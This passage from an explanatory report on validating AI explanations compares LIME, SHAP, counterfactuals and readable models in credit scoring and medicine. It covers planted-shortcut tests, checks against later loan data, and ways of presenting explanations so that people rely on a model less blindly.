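| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants the model would approve | Change in estimated risk | Rejected applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance, although it performed well on simple models. Part of the problem may be how people used it. Two of the three LIME versions ranked features by the size of their weights, ignoring their sign, so some of the supposed reasons for rejection may have counted in the applicant's favour. But even for the best LIME version, the model would have approved 20% of the similar applicants, compared with 6% for the worst of the SHAP versions that used only positive values.

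A test that removes an explanation's top features needs a comparison with removing random features. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), removing LIME's top three features changed an XGBoost model's predictions about as much as removing 82 features. On its own, that result could mean that the predictions depended almost entirely on those three features, or that removing any three would have had the same effect.

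### Planting a shortcut

The sixth check tests the explanation method rather than the postcode. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers train a model that must use a known feature, then check whether the explanations identify that feature. The validator can do this by adding a made-up field called "form version" to a copy of the training data. She assigns the outcomes at random, half of them defaults, so nothing about the borrowers predicts them. She then sets the form version to B for every borrower who defaults and A for the rest. A model that gets nearly all new cases right must be relying on the form version.

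Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which some people read as explanations, and found that they failed. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other, so that only these words predicted the label. The model was over 97% accurate, but these words received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

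A shortcut that decides every case is much easier to find than a real one, so the validator also plants a rare shortcut. She gives one applicant in 50 a made-up campaign code, changes most of those applicants' outcomes to default, and trains a new model. She then changes the code and reruns the model to confirm that it uses the code. LIME's lists of ten features include the code for 91 of 100 applicants who have it, but its lists of six include it for only 38. When she trains another model with the codes assigned at random, the code appears on four of 100 lists of ten. The lender decides to use lists of ten for validation.

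This check measures how often LIME misses a shortcut or raises a false alarm, which none of the earlier checks can do. But it can't show whether the lender's actual model relies on a shortcut. Good results on a single-column shortcut may also not carry over to one that combines several columns.

### Testing on loans from a later period

Finally, the validator asks the lender's fraud team about the area. During the years covered by the training data, a criminal group had used addresses there to apply for loans it never meant to repay. The group has since left. If the group caused the pattern, people in the area should now default less often than the model predicts.

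The validator needs later loans that the lender made without this model, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender has such loans from the year after the fraud ended, when it used an older scorecard.

| Later loans | Model's average estimate | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the suspect area | 19% | 11% |
| 20,000 elsewhere | 10% | 10% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the suspect area, where the 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 9% to 13%. The model is accurate elsewhere, so a general improvement in the economy doesn't explain it either. The lender retrains the model without the location fields and reconsiders the applicants it refused. The validator also checks whether the new model can reconstruct the postcode from other columns. Cickovic and Serafino recall the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared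 to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, even though gender wasn't an input.

Scoring the suspect area separately is important because an error of eight percentage points for 2% of applicants changes the average estimate by only 0.16 points, which a test on all later loans would easily miss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a similar problem in medical imaging, where small datasets often contain too few patients without the shortcut. To test a model that relies on the portable X-ray machine, a hospital would need images from somewhere that uses the machine for every patient.

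Only this last check gives evidence about whether the postcode is spurious. The first six compare the explanation with the model, with other models or with a planted rule, not with what new borrowers did, so they would have given the same results if living in the area did make people less likely to repay.

New data alone can't settle the question, though. If the pattern had continued, the same kind of fraud might have continued too. If a factory closure had caused the original defaults, the pattern could have disappeared even though it once had a meaningful cause. The validator based the conclusion on both the later loans and what the fraud team knew.

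### Grouped and conditional attributions

The fourth and fifth checks became easier to interpret once the validator treated the location fields as a group. LIME can also treat them as a group by replacing all their values at once with those of another real applicant. It then reports one weight for location instead of splitting it between postcode and house prices. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations by group, but warn that defining meaningful groups among many correlated variables can become a separate research task.

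Grouping can also make explanations more stable, because LIME has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of samples. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) reports that patches following a scanned document's structure gave more consistent results than ordinary superpixels and helped reveal shortcuts. In a lender's table, however, a group can hide a shortcut among legitimate features. If "location and housing" included the applicant's mortgage payments, a large weight for the group would look reasonable. A validator therefore needs to see the separate features as well.

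Conditional attribution methods keep the features separate but account for their correlations. According to Cickovic and Serafino, conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, and causal SHAP requires a diagram of which features cause which others. Both take a lot of computation and easily become unreliable when there are many features. An exact Shapley calculation for 25 features involves about 34 million combinations, and the conditional version needs a reliable average for each one. Software therefore uses approximations, which add errors. These methods can also attribute a decision to features the model never uses, as in the earlier body mass index example, so they are a poor choice for telling the applicant why this model refused her.

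### Counterfactual explanations

The lender can check a counterfactual explanation by running the model with the suggested change, so the check doesn't depend on how well a surrogate fits. But the search for a counterfactual usually leaves out changes the person can't reasonably make. If the search rules out moving house, the lender might tell the applicant that she would be approved with 12% less debt. That could be true and useful to her, yet hide any effect of her postcode on the decision. A validator looking for shortcuts should run the search again without those restrictions.

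Counterfactuals may not be practical for complex models. FinRegLab asked companies to find each rejected applicant a feasible route to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. For complex models, the proposed changes often failed to reverse the decision unless there were many of them or they were unrealistically large. People may also respond in ways the search doesn't cover, for example by paying off a credit card with a personal loan. In medicine, Brankovic and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can add to clinicians' mental load in intensive care, where decisions are urgent.

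### Models simple enough to read

A model that people can read directly doesn't need a surrogate, which could misrepresent it. If the lender used a scorecard, the validator could see how many points it took off for the postcode. She wouldn't need the first three checks, but she would still have to test the scorecard on new loans because it could contain a shortcut.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression remains the default in regulated consumer lending. It also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of models scored 3–5 AUC points higher (0.03–0.05). More recent results differ on whether complexity still brings such a gain:

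| Data | Readable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | Logistic regression: 0.665 | XGBoost: 0.669 |
| Lending Club loans | Explainable boosting machine: 0.674 | XGBoost: 0.669 |
| US credit card applicants | Logistic regression: 0.820 | XGBoost: 0.871 |
| Synthetic heart attack records | Logistic regression: 0.90 | Random forest: 0.96 |

The Lending Club figures come from *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025). The researchers trained their models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three and a half years. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each feature, so anyone can plot how income, for example, affects the score. It did slightly better than XGBoost, and using more than ten of the 87 features brought no substantial improvement. The researchers did not tune the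 models extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have outperformed the explainable boosting machine.

The best evidence for keeping a complex model comes from FinRegLab's credit card data. Given pairs of one random defaulter and one random non-defaulter, XGBoost ranked 12.9% in the wrong order, compared with 18.0% for logistic regression. That could mean fewer bad loans and fewer good applicants refused. But XGBoost had 652 features and the logistic regression only 44. A small neural network with the same 44 features did worse than the logistic regression, getting 19.8% wrong, so the extra features may account for much of XGBoost's advantage. One company also supplied a 20-feature model designed to be more transparent. FinRegLab kept the companies' results anonymous, but none of their models got more than 15.6% wrong, so this one must have closed nearly half of the gap between logistic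 regression and XGBoost, or more.

The heart attack figures come from the UK pilot described earlier, and results on synthetic patients are weak evidence about a real hospital.

A lender or hospital should therefore train a readable model on the same features as the complex one and test both on later data. If the complex model is clearly more accurate, there is a good case for keeping it and running all seven checks.

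Simplifying a model too far can worsen its predictions. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a single equation that predicted loan default from 42 features and simplified it step by step. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.10 on these data.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 |
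| About seven features | 0.885 |
| Only the direction of each effect | 0.642 |
| Scorecard with yes/no conditions | 0.329 |
| Count of conditions met | 0.300 |

Removing most of the features barely reduced the model's performance, but turning numbers into yes/no conditions reduced it severely. The researchers chose to split each feature at its median rather than at the best cut-off, so a well-designed scorecard should lose less performance.

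The seven-feature version also shows how a readable model can expose a problem. Its features include the total interest received, the size of the last payment and the time since that payment. Six of the seven exist only after the lender has made the loan, so the model can't be used to decide who should get one. A loan officer could see this from the rule itself, without LIME. Lumadjeng and colleagues asked 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, how a given condition affected the prediction. At least 92% of the answers were correct for every version, but the survey did not test whether anyone would notice an unsuitable feature.

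### Changing what people see and when

Recording a doctor's or loan officer's judgement before showing them the model's answer takes little effort, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In the skin study described earlier, asking for a diagnosis first made no significant difference to final accuracy. The record is still worth keeping so that reviewers can later examine decisions that changed after the person saw the model's answer.

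Asking users questions may help more than showing them another chart. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that reflective questions about the AI's suggestions made people more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice, while visual explanations had no significant effect. In the postcode case, the screen could display the question "Would you refuse this applicant if she lived elsewhere?" to the officer.

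Showing the model's uncertainty doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were falsely reassuring. The study is small, and the figure doesn't show how often the experts would have agreed without the score.

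A lender could also show how uncertain an explanation is by adding a range to each of LIME's bars, based on repeated runs, and could withhold the chart when the surrogate fits badly. Brankovic and colleagues recommend measuring confidence in explanations, partly because clinicians trust explanations more when they know the confidence level. Showing it may not lead to better decisions, though, because a narrow range could make a consistently wrong explanation more convincing.

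Another option is to show reasons why the AI might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing these counter-explanations only when users' trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Showing them all the time helped less. In one task, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none, perhaps because they stopped reading them closely. A hospital that wanted to copy this approach would need a way to tell when a doctor trusted the model too much.

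Filtering the variables shown in an explanation could make shortcuts harder to catch. Brankovic and colleagues advise showing clinicians only variables that are highly relevant and that they can act on. This saves time on a busy ward, but it would hide "X-ray taken on a portable machine" while the model continued to use it. If a hospital filters the list for its doctors, someone else has to review the full list.
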